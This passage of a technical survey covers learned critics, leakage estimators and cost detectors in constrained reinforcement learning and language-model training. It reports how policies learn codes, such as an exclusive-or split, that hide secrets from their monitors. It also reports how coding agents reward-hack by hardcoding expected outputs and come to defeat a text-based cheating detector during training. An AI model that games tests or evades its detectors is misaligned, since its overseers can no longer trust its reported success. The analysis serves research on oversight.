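An adversarial critic must be able to recognise what the policy is doing wrong, and Cai and colleagues expect that it must be at least as capable as the policy. When they stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict, accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent. As the policy improves, even a good critic may have to guess. Random verdicts produce random rewards, which made training unstable in their experiments. Letting the critic declare a tie reduces this noise. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, declaring one gives it a higher expected reward than a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the policy receives a steady reward instead of a random one.

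An auditor trained to detect one kind of exploit may not detect others well. Beigi and colleagues measured how often an auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on excessive length scored 75 to 77 per cent on each other's task. Transfer between code gaming and either of these tasks, in both directions, gave only 55 to 62 per cent. An auditor's scores are therefore weak evidence about kinds of exploit that its hacker never explored.

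An adversary can also be too strong. If the critic can assign any cost to untried actions, the worst-case critic that fits the data gives them all the maximum cost, and the policy can only imitate the data. Cheng and colleagues bound the size of their critic's weights for a similar reason, and found the bound crucial for stable learning across values of β. Increasing the exponent on the auditor's confidence at first both reduced exploits and improved performance. Above 2 for sycophancy and length, or 3 for code, further increases still reduced exploits but also suppressed good answers.

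### What finite training delivers

The guarantees for ATAC, PDCA and WSAC assume that the policy's updates have vanishing regret, meaning that over many rounds they do almost as well as the best fixed policy would have done against the same sequence of critics. One standard update rule has an average regret of order:

(1/(1 − γ)²)√(log A/K)

Here A is the number of actions, K is the number of rounds, and rewards are at most 1 per step. For γ = 0.99 and five actions, reducing this to 1, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100, takes about 160 million rounds, up to a constant factor. ATAC's experiments updated a neural network 1.8 million times with Adam, an optimiser that has no regret guarantee for such networks. Their good results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem does not explain them.

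Like the earlier proofs for multiplier methods, the theorems describe a mixture, in which the program picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for a whole episode. The last policy may break a budget that the mixture meets. If half the policies have a cost of 10 and half have a cost of 40, the average is 25, but the last policy may have a cost of 40. Such a spread is likely with PDCA because its multiplier switches between zero and the maximum.

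On the medium Hopper dataset, ATAC's final policy scored 85.6, and the best of nine checkpoints scored 102.8. Choosing that checkpoint required running the policies and measuring their true rewards. Under a cost budget, the designer would also have to measure each checkpoint's true cost, then test the chosen one on new episodes to avoid selection bias.

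## When the cost is leaked information

The critics in the last two sections could usually learn from correct costs, because a simulator can count a robot's collisions. Nobody can count leaks this way, so designers rely on a leakage estimator, which tries to infer the secret from the policy's outputs. Apart from sampling noise, such an estimator can only underestimate leakage.

### Leakage as mutual information

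Let u be the secret and a the policy's output. The entropy H(u) measures how uncertain an observer is about the secret beforehand:

H(u) = −E[log p(u)]

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A secret with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the output reduces this uncertainty:

I(u; a) = H(u) − H(u | a) = H(u) + E[log p(u | a)]

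It is zero exactly when the output is independent of the secret, and it equals H(u) when the output always gives the secret away.

Accuracy above chance is a cruder measure of leakage than mutual information. Suppose one client in ten has an illness, and a program sends each client one of two letters. Half the clients get the first letter, and all of them are healthy. The other half get the second, and 20 per cent of them are ill. "Healthy" is the best guess for every client, so reading the letters doesn't raise an observer's accuracy above 90 per cent. The mutual information is still 0.11 bits, because a client who gets the second letter is twice as likely as average to be ill.

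Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, train policies under a limit on this quantity. They note that removing the secret from the policy's inputs is not enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for it, as a postcode can for race. The designer also has to decide what the observer sees. The observer can learn at least as much from all the actions as from one, and at least as much from the actions and the non-secret part of the state together as from the actions alone.

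### What a classifier can establish

The probability p(u | a) is rarely available, because computing it means averaging over everything else that influences the policy. Designers train a classifier q(u | a) in its place. Adding and subtracting log q gives, for any classifier:

I(u; a) = H(u) + E[log q(u | a)] + E[KL(p(· | a) ‖ q(· | a))]

The KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

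I(u; a) ≥ H(u) + E[log q(u | a)]

In the earlier negotiation example, a classifier guesses whether a buyer's highest price is in the upper or lower half of its range, and is right 80 per cent of the time. If it always gives its guess a probability of 0.8, its expected log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.72 bits. The messages therefore carry at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the price.

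The dropped KL term is the gap between the estimated and actual leakage. A policy can lower the estimate by revealing less, or by revealing the secret in a form that the classifier decodes poorly, which increases the KL term. An estimate under budget therefore shows that this classifier extracts little, but another classifier may extract more.

Taking the higher of several classifiers' estimates, as a pessimistic cost critic does, brings the figure closer to the truth, but the result is still a lower bound. To certify a policy, the designer needs an upper bound. One exists for any fixed distribution r over outputs:

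I(u; a) ≤ E[log p(a | u) − log r(a)]

But this requires p(a | u), the exact probability of each output given the secret, which again means averaging over all the policy's other inputs.

The lower bound holds only on average. Scoring a classifier on the outputs it was trained on can overestimate the leakage, because the classifier may have memorised them. If the designer also has to estimate H(u), fitting the wrong distribution to the secret raises the leakage estimate too.

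### A secret split between two bits

Suppose a policy outputs two bits. It picks the first at random, then makes the second equal to the first if the secret is 0 and different if the secret is 1. The secret is the exclusive-or of the two bits:

| First bit | Second bit | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who sees both bits knows the secret, so the leakage is 1 bit. Suppose the estimator is a linear classifier that gives the secret a probability σ(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c) of being 1. Given either bit alone, the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero when all three parameters are zero, and because the loss is convex, this is the best fit. The classifier then gives a probability of one half in every case, so its expected log-probability is −1 bit and the estimated leakage is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

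A linear rule chosen for accuracy could still get three of the four cases right, so an accuracy test might detect the leak. A linear classifier that also receives the product b₁b₂ as an input recovers the secret completely, as does a network with a hidden layer.

Training can find such a code. Suppose the policy earns reward when a partner program acts on the secret. The policy earns the same reward whether it sends the secret as a plain bit or as an exclusive-or, but the plain bit incurs the full leakage penalty and the exclusive-or incurs none, so any positive multiplier favours the code. Raising the multiplier would deter a policy from disclosing the secret plainly, but it has no effect on a policy that uses the code.

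The example also shows why the choice of observer matters. If the policy sends the two bits at successive steps and the budget covers each action separately, even a perfect estimator will correctly estimate zero leakage at each step. An observer who already knows the second bit from another source learns the secret from the first.

### Training a policy to hide part of its state

Cundy and Ermon give each time step its own limit and its own multiplier. Their estimate uses a classifier's score for the true secret:

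s(u, a) = log q(u | a) − log q(u)

The score is positive when the output makes the true secret easier to guess, and its average is the estimated leakage. The classifier is fit to the policy's latest outputs, then held constant while the policy is updated. If the classifier is optimal, holding it constant does not change the gradient of the leakage bound, because a small change in the classifier does not alter the bound to first order.

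They derive two gradient estimators. The model-free version uses a classifier that sees every action and every non-secret state x in an episode τ and predicts the whole sequence of secrets:

∇I ≈ E[s(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ, uₜ)]

This method treats the score as a cost for the episode and needs no knowledge of how the environment works. It targets an upper bound on the leakage from any single action. But the classifier estimates that bound from below, so the result could be higher or lower than the single-action leakage.

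The model-based version targets a single action directly. The leakage at step t depends partly on earlier actions, which affect the states in which the policy acts at that step:

∇Iₜ ≈ E[s(uₜ, aₜ)(∇log π(aₜ | xₜ, uₜ) + Σ ρ ∇log π(a′ | x′, u′))]

The sum runs over the earlier steps and averages over the actions a′ that the policy could have taken at each one. The weight ρ is the probability of the next state given a′, divided by its probability averaged over all the policy's actions. An action that makes the next state twice as likely as average has a ρ of 2. Computing ρ requires a model of the environment. But if the classifier is held constant, s(uₜ, aₜ) is an ordinary cost at step t, so a standard score-function gradient could also train the policy without such a model, although the gradient would be noisier.

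In their simplest experiment, an assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps. The secret is which of four internet addresses the owner has, and the mirror site that matches the address is the fastest. Without a constraint, the policy always picks the matching mirror and leaks 1.38 nats, almost the maximum of log 4 = 1.39. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With the constraint, the policy spends its first step buying a VPN, which makes every mirror reasonably fast, and then always uses the same mirror. It leaks 0.0047 nats. A differentially private algorithm, which protects privacy by adding noise, still leaked 0.11 nats at its highest noise setting and earned less reward (7.5 against 8.1), although its guarantee concerns a different kind of privacy.

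This task had only four secrets and a few actions, so Cundy and Ermon counted frequencies instead of training a classifier. They also used the true model of the environment. The result is good evidence for the gradient formula, but it doesn't show how a policy behaves against a learned estimator.

A second experiment does use one. The policy pushes a particle in one of four directions to keep it near the centre of a plane while random forces disturb it, and one of the particle's two coordinates is secret. The classifier predicts a normal distribution for that coordinate. Training drove the estimated leakage to zero. Cundy and Ermon then measured the leakage again with a kernel density estimate, which does not assume a normal distribution. This second estimate started to rise at later time steps, as the secret's distribution became less normal.

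For example, suppose that when the policy pushes left, the secret is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and when it pushes right, the secret is 0 with probability 1/2 and √2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each. Both cases have mean 0 and variance 1, so the classifier fits the same normal distribution to both and estimates zero leakage. If the two pushes are equally common, the true leakage is 1 bit.

An experiment in their appendix also seems to underestimate leakage. A delivery agent serves clients from two groups and should not reveal which group a client belongs to. The model-free method lowered the estimated leakage over a whole episode from about 0.45 to about 0.35. The observer in this version also sees the client's starting position, which is normally distributed with variance 0.5 and a mean of 0 for one group and 2 for the other. That position alone carries about 0.50 nats of information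 about the group, so both estimates are too low if the listed settings are right.

### An adversary at 49 per cent and an attacker at 56

The clearest test of a fooled leakage estimator comes from text classification. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used the numbers to predict the tweet's sentiment, while an adversary used them to guess the author's race. The encoder learned to produce numbers that helped the classifier and made the adversary fail. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

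After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0 per cent of the time, so the encoder seemed to have removed the information. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its outputs. With the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets, the new classifier was right 56.0 per cent of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7 per cent.

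The same pattern appeared when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The table shows how far each model's score is from 50 per cent, in percentage points. Scores below 50 also indicate leaked information, because an observer can reverse the guesses.

| Task and hidden attribute | Adversary in training | New attacker | New attacker, encoder trained without an adversary |
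|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 1.0 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Mentions, race | 3.9 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 0.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Mentions, age | 0.4 | 7.3 | 9.4 |

Adversarial training removed some information. But for gender, the attacker kept 84 per cent of the advantage it would have had without protection, even though the adversary performed almost at chance.

An accuracy of 56 per cent implies a leak of only about 0.01 bits per tweet, but small leaks add up. If an attacker has 100 tweets by one author and makes independent errors on them, a majority vote will be right about 89 per cent of the time.

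Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the leakage arose because the encoder had memorised how to remove this information from its training tweets without learning a general rule. But attackers trained and tested only on those tweets still reached 58 to 64 per cent accuracy. They also tried to strengthen the adversary, but no setting removed all the leakage. Using five adversaries at once cut the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, while using ten made the main task impossible to learn. Larger adversaries helped with gender but not with race in the sentiment task, and periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did not help.

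### A claim of lasting protection

Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*. They trained encoders that turn a photograph into a small, distorted image, aiming to hide whether it shows one kind of place, such as an army base, while keeping another kind recognisable.

They too saw classifiers recover once the encoder was frozen, and traced this to the usual training objective, which rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong. A classifier that is wrong 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question can reverse its answers and be right 90 per cent of the time. They instead train the encoder towards the opposite of whatever the adversary currently predicts, right or wrong, which lowers the adversary's confidence. They describe the resulting protection as permanent.

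To check it, they trained new classifiers on the frozen encoders until accuracy stopped improving:

| Objective and hidden category | Adversary in training | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, army base | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Usual, airport terminal | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| Modified, army base | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Modified, airport terminal | 53.6% | 73.5% |

On the original photographs, classifiers reached 98.3 per cent accuracy for army bases and 96.7 per cent for airport terminals. The modified objective therefore gave substantial protection that remained after retraining, but an accuracy of 73.5 per cent still means a leak of at least 0.17 bits, so "permanent" is too strong a word for it. The adversary's scores in training also wrongly ranked the usual objective as slightly safer, when it leaked far more.

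### A theorem on adversarial removal

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that an adversary's accuracy can fail to distinguish a clean representation from one that still uses the hidden attribute. The proof assumes favourable conditions, with fixed features that each serve either the main task or the attribute. A linear layer combines the features, and both the main classifier and the adversary are linear. The main classifier is trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest example.

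The theorem's crucial assumption is that the attribute's features also help to predict the main label on those nearest examples. Under this assumption, there is a combination that depends on the attribute, has a larger margin than the clean one, and leaves the adversary's accuracy unchanged. Under further assumptions about how strongly the labels correlate, it also scores better than the clean one on the combined adversarial objective.

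For example, let m be a feature whose sign gives a person's profession, and p a feature whose sign gives their gender. Four kinds of record are equally common: (m, p) = (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Scoring profession by m alone gives a margin of 1. Scoring it by m + 0.5p, with the weight vector rescaled to the same length, gives a margin of 1.34, so training favors this score for the main classifier. An adversary that predicts gender from the sign of either score is right half the time. Yet changing only the gender feature of the first record from 1 to −1 cuts its combined score from 1.34 to 0.45.

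The theorem shows that a bad solution exists and may be preferred, but its assumptions do not hold exactly in real networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without those assumptions, on language-inference and Twitter data. On the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the main classifier's reliance on gender or race. In another test, adversarial training caused a classifier that had not used the unwanted attribute to start using it.

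They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's test because an attribute can be present in a representation without the main classifier using it. That objection matters for fairness, which concerns what drives a decision. It doesn't apply to a leak, because if the observer can see the representation, its contents are exposed whether or not the main classifier uses them.

Their results also show a difficulty when the task is related to the secret. If profession predicts gender 80 per cent of the time, then any output that reveals profession reveals gender with about the same accuracy. A leakage budget of zero would therefore prevent the policy from doing the task.

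### The fresh-attacker test

Elazar and Goldberg advise designers to check a representation for leaked information with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. Designers can run the same test on a policy.

1. The designer freezes the policy.
2. The policy produces new outputs for known secrets, under the conditions in which it will operate. The designer records everything that the observer would see, such as a whole conversation.
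3. New classifiers, with random starting weights and several architectures, train on one part of these outputs until their accuracy on a second part stops rising.
4. The designer scores the best of them on a third part that no classifier has seen, and converts the score into a lower bound on the leakage.
5. The designer compares this bound with the estimate from training, and with the same test on a policy trained without a leakage penalty.

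This reverses the earlier test of a finished critic against a new policy by testing a finished policy against a new critic. If the new bound is well above the training estimate, that estimate was too low by at least the difference.

Stopping the classifier's training too early can ruin the test. Some of Pittaluga and colleagues' classifiers needed up to 4.5 million updates on the encoded images, while all those trained on the original photographs passed 90 per cent accuracy within 20,000. The test also needs a large sample, because distinguishing 51 per cent accuracy from 50 at two standard errors takes about 10,000 outputs.

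A successful attack proves that information leaked, but a failed one is only weak evidence that none did, because an attack also gives only a lower bound on the leakage. For example, a new linear classifier would give an estimate of zero for the exclusive-or code, as the old one did. Average leakage can also be low even when a few outputs disclose the secret completely. If one output in 1,000 states a one-bit secret and the rest reveal nothing, the leakage is 0.001 bits and the best attacker is right 50.05 per cent of the time. A designer who cares about each disclosure has to look at the most revealing outputs as well as the mean.

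If the designer keeps retraining until a policy passes the attacker's check, the attacker is no longer a reliable check, just as any second estimator would not be. The next check then needs new outputs and preferably a different kind of attacker.

### A leakage budget for encrypted messages

Some recent systems set an explicit budget for the estimated leakage. In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) train a transmitter to send English sentences by radio so that a receiver with a secret key can reconstruct them but an eavesdropper without it cannot.

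The leakage estimator, InfoNCE, is a matching test. It receives the eavesdropper's version of one message and 512 candidate originals, and gives each candidate a probability of being the right one. The estimate is log 512 plus the average log-probability given to the right candidate. Blind guessing gives every candidate a probability of 1/512, so the estimate is zero. Perfect matching gives log 512, or 6.24 nats, which is the maximum however much the signal reveals.

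The leakage budget is 0.5 nats, and a multiplier rises while the estimated leakage exceeds it. Kaaki and colleagues state that this constrains the estimate but does not bound the information actually leaked. On a channel with steady noise, at the best signal quality they tested, the eavesdropper's reconstruction score fell from 0.233 to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the intended receiver's fell only from 0.892 to 0.877. The estimated leakage was still over budget, at 0.82 nats, or 0.75 with an extra layer that disturbs the signal.

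One possible reason is that they cap the multiplier at 1.5, so the penalty cannot keep growing until the policy complies. The multiplier starts at 0.2 and can change in 5,500 rounds. With their step size of 0.001, an excess of 0.3 nats would raise it to the cap in about 4,300 of those rounds.

These tests use the eavesdropper that trained alongside the transmitter. Kaaki and colleagues make no claim about an eavesdropper retrained against the finished system, so the low reconstruction score is open to the same doubt as the 49.0 per cent in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment.

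### Language models as leakage judges

For an agent that negotiates in ordinary language, the secret may be a budget, a deadline or a medical condition, and a reply can hint at it in countless ways. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, use a language model as the attacker. During training, an opponent model that has not seen the client's file reads the conversation and tries to reconstruct the private facts. A second model, the judge, compares these guesses with the file. It gives each fact a recovery score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and the leakage L is the average score, with more weight on sensitive facts. The agent's reward is:

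R = U − 0.5L

U is the judge's score for progress on the client's task. Because the penalty is finite, a reply that leaks information can still increase the reward if it raises U enough. For example, a reply that raises U from 0.67 to 1 increases the reward as long as it adds less than 0.66 to L.

Training lowered leakage and raised task scores in all three models:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
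|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

When Huang and colleagues removed the opponent's attempt at inference and had the judge compare replies directly with the list of secrets, leakage in Qwen3-4B was 22.6 percentage points higher.

The opponent stays fixed during training, so the agent could adapt to its particular weaknesses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced that opponent, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5 per cent of its leakage reduction and Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.5 per cent, so most of the improvement transfers. This is a weaker test than training a new attacker against the agent, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had no chance to learn what the agent's replies reveal.

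Another result suggests that the reported leakage understates what a persistent opponent can learn. Huang and colleagues ran the same opponent at four settings of temperature, which controls how much its guesses vary. Leakage was about 26 per cent at each setting, but the four runs recovered partly different secrets, and pooling them recovered 26 to 39 per cent more than any single run. The headline figures average over four runs, so they leave out the extra secrets an opponent can recover by trying four times.

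The judge is also a learned estimator. Its leakage scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 on 60 cases, and replacing the judge with another model did not change the ranking of the agents. Both checks support the comparison between agents more than the absolute level of leakage, which is what a budget limits.

### Rewards that require a clean output

The alternative to a finite penalty is a gate, which withholds the whole reward if the detector finds any leak. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) uses a gate to train a small model that runs on a user's device and rewrites questions before a more powerful model in the cloud sees them. The small model should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for help with a computer script. Each training question comes with lists of the details the task needs and the private details it doesn't need.

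A rewrite scores −1 if the detector finds any unnecessary private detail. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 1, depending on how many necessary details it keeps, with a deduction for excessive length. An empty rewrite also scores −1, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by returning nothing.

The gate prevents the policy from accepting a penalty for a detected leak in exchange for a higher score. Suppose a clean rewrite scores 0.8 and an undetected leaking one scores 1. If the detector catches a fraction p of such leaks, leaking has an expected score of 1 − 2p under the gate, which beats the clean rewrite only when p is below 10 per cent. With a finite penalty of 0.5 for a complete leak, the expected score is 1 − 0.5p, which beats the clean rewrite whenever p is below 40 per cent. In both cases, a leak that the detector never catches still scores 1.

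Its detector is a matching rule that reports a leak if every content word of a private detail appears in the rewrite, or if BERTScore, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, exceeds 0.3. The detector uses both tests because a model could evade either one alone by paraphrasing. Some paraphrases may still evade both. For example, "Type 2 diabetes" could become "someone who takes metformin and counts carbohydrates", which shares no content words with the original but reveals almost as much to the cloud model. The rule also skips any private detail that shares words with a necessary one, to avoid penalizing the model for keeping useful content, so those details can leak undetected.

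A gate can also make learning harder. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several rewrites of the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every rewrite in the group leaks, all of them score −1, so a rewrite that leaks one detail is reinforced no more than one that leaks five. A graded penalty would still give the rewrite with one leaked detail a higher score.

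*Need to Know* evaluates privacy with the same two kinds of matching it uses in training, so a paraphrase that escaped the detector in training would probably escape the evaluation too. In a fresh-attacker test, the designer would give the finished model's rewrites to a language model that wasn't used in training and ask it to infer each private detail. The designer would then repeat the test on versions from which a person had deleted the private details, and compare the two success rates to separate leaks from lucky guesses.

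## Learned cost models and detectors in language-model training

Developers limit other harms from chatbots and coding agents much as they limit leaks with leakage judges. A cost model or detector scores each finished output, and training uses the score without backpropagating through the scorer. Nobody measures the true harm during training, so an error in the score distorts both the policy's update and the multiplier.

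### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary preference training, people judge which of two answers is better overall. This is hard when the user has asked for help with a crime, because a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), labellers instead ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also marked every answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety marks were used to train a cost model C.

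Take a pair in which labellers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂. Let s be +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The cost model's loss on this pair is:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point, which a budget needs, by pushing the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 2 and a safe one −1, for a loss of 0.49. Adding 10 to both scores raises the loss to 9.05, almost all of it from the safe answer's term.

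Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every answer's score, then limited only the average because the per-answer limit is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A multiplier rises while the average is over the limit. But the scores have no upper or lower bound, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero. If training lowers the nine safe answers to −2, the average falls to −0.9, and replacing one of them with a harmful answer that scores 7 only brings it back to zero. A policy could therefore meet the limit by making harmless answers look even safer.

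Safe RLHF describes three rounds of training, starting from the chat model Alpaca-7B, with new labels collected in each round. Both answers were unsafe in 44 per cent of the labelled pairs in the first round, 21 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. However, the later rounds also added deliberate attempts to provoke harm and many more safety-related prompts that the model already handled well, so the drop overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B. Their judgements are better evidence than a falling cost score, because the policy never trained directly against those judgements.

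### Faults in the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. In one example, a writer asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is that the character can't without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scores this answer 0.80, on the unsafe side, and gives 0.70 to a refusal that describes social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Both answers are labeled "safe". Overestimates like these make a policy needlessly evasive. Pandit and colleagues also report harmful answers that the model rates as safe, which are the errors a policy can exploit.

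Pandit and colleagues also criticize the comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten pairs to compare but only five safety labels. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons push up the score of the most harmful one. They give a five-answer example in which that answer is scored as unsafe.

Whether this happens depends on how often each label counts. Suppose all five scores start at zero. Each of the four comparisons pushes the most harmful answer's score up with a force of ½, and its safety label pushes the score down with a force of ½. If the label counts once, the score rises above zero at the first update. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, the label counts in all four pairs, so it balances the comparisons at first, and the score then drops below zero as the other four fall. Scores of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy every comparison and every label, so the two kinds of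 term don't conflict in principle. The fault is therefore a risk when labels have too little weight or training stops early, and less of a structural flaw than Pandit and colleagues suggest.

They replace the comparisons with a classifier trained on single answers, each labelled safe or unsafe. It agrees with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time. Its output is a probability, so a harmless answer that already scores 0.05 can lower its score by at most another 0.05. This also prevents most of the offsetting in Safe RLHF's average. The labels ignore the user's intent, so any information that could assist misuse counts as unsafe.

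### What the certificate covers

Pandit and colleagues also drop the adjustable multiplier. With R(π) for the expected reward, Ĉ(π) for the average estimated cost and d for the budget, their policy maximises:

R(π) − λ max(0, Ĉ(π) − d)

The weight λ is fixed and the penalty applies only above the budget, much as in the offline method WSAC. By their theorem, the policy that maximises this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, provided that rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε.

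As in the argument for WSAC's limit, the policy's penalty cannot exceed its advantage in reward, which here is measured against the best policy within the budget. That advantage is at most R_max if rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the advantage can reach 2R_max, and λ must be twice as large for this argument to hold. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R_max.

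The paper states that the guarantee applies to the average cost, not to each answer. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the exact maximum of the objective, which it may not. The larger limitation is that the estimated cost Ĉ comes from a learned model, so the true cost can exceed the budget by ε plus the estimation gap. The 92 per cent agreement doesn't bound this gap, because a trained policy's answers can differ from those used to test the classifier.

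The human evaluations are more informative about real harm. Evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to bypass safety training. This is evidence that the method is an improvement, but a preference rate cannot show whether the policy met a budget.

### Detectors of cheating as penalties

In programming tasks, the cost can measure cheating. A coding agent earns its reward when its program passes visible tests, which it can do without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of such cheating, then used the detectors' scores as penalties when training policies.

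The dataset contains 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the attempts, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. A human annotator, helped by a language model, reviewed a sample of 305 and agreed with 97 per cent of the labels. The labels mark any attempt to cheat, whether or not it succeeded.

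Jiang and colleagues measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random cheating attempt a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to detect attempts reached 0.96 to 0.998. Detectors trained to detect only successful cheats scored 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts, because their training data counted failed cheats as negative examples. The error is in the definition of the cost, so better training on the same labels would not fix it.

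The HACKTRACE detector uses the policy's activations to score each token the policy writes, then averages the eight highest scores. Beigi and colleagues' auditor similarly uses a reward model's activations. A text detector that takes less compute uses only the words and word pairs in the finished files. It was trained on the same data as the HACKTRACE detector, so comparing the two tests the effect of their inputs more than the effect of what they were trained to detect.

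In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the agent could not edit the tests. Its reward was:

R − λψ

R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score, between 0 and 1. Each step used eight attempts at one problem. The table gives results on 60 separate problems with λ = 10. Each figure for training with a penalty comes from 7 to 17 runs. Cheating is the share of passing programs that cheated, and honest success is the share of all attempts that passed without cheating, both as judged by GPT-5.4.

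| Detector used as penalty | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest success | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Text | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| Simple features of the code | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| HACKTRACE | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

The figures for training without a penalty are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different ones for the same setting, 93.4 per cent cheating and 5.0 per cent honest success. With either set of figures, every detector prevented most of the cheating at first and led to far more honest success than training without a penalty.

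The text detector then failed. Over steps 121 to 240 of eight longer runs, 46 per cent of the passing programs in training cheated, compared with 1.5 per cent under HACKTRACE at the same steps. The text detector's AUC on these programs was 0.13 to 0.18, so it usually rated cheating programs as more honest than honest ones. Selection can push AUC below chance because the penalty discourages high-scoring cheats, leaving mostly low-scoring ones, while honest programs keep their usual spread of scores. An unused HACKTRACE detector flagged 96 per cent of the cheats from these steps, which shows the value of keeping a separate estimator for checking.

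The size of this failure varied greatly between runs. Most of the cheating came from a few runs, so the 95 per cent interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.08 to 0.78. The interval for the text detector's 19.8 per cent in the table is 0.5 to 47.6 per cent, and elsewhere the paper reports 13 to 14 per cent for cheating on separate problems. The experiment shows that a policy can defeat a detector of this kind within 240 steps, but gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

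Accuracy before training did not predict which detector would stay accurate during training. On problems with read-only tests, the text detector started with an AUC of 0.967 and the detector based on simple code features with 0.973. The code-feature detector stayed accurate through all 240 steps of use as a penalty, with an AUC of 0.98 on the policy's own programs. It also preserved more honest success than HACKTRACE, which reads activations, so reading activations was not necessary to prevent cheating here.

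### What detection costs in honest success

Longer training reduced honest success even where cheating stayed rare. With HACKTRACE, honest success fell from 30.8 per cent in the first 120 steps to 19.9 per cent (interval about 12 to 27 per cent) over steps 260 to 360. An "honest" program can still be incorrect. With earlier versions of the detector and a weight of at least 2, honest programs that passed the hidden tests made up only 16 to 17 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty.

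A detector that overestimates the cost of honest work can lead a policy to stop attempting tasks. Jiang and colleagues also tested a self-report probe, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes" and read the model's activations at that point. One version gave honest passing programs an average penalty of 1.99 late in the first 120 steps. A pass earned 1, so an honest success received a total reward of about −1, and submitting nothing could score higher. The share of attempts with an empty solution rose from 41 per cent at step 120 to 90 per cent at step 360, while honest success fell to 2 per cent. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout, so the policy would have looked successful if judged only by its cheating rate.

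Refitting the probe with more complete labels prevented most of this loss. Over steps 260 to 360, honest success was 26.2 per cent and cheating was 0.5 per cent. Both are slightly better than the HACKTRACE results, although the difference in honest success is too small to be conclusive.

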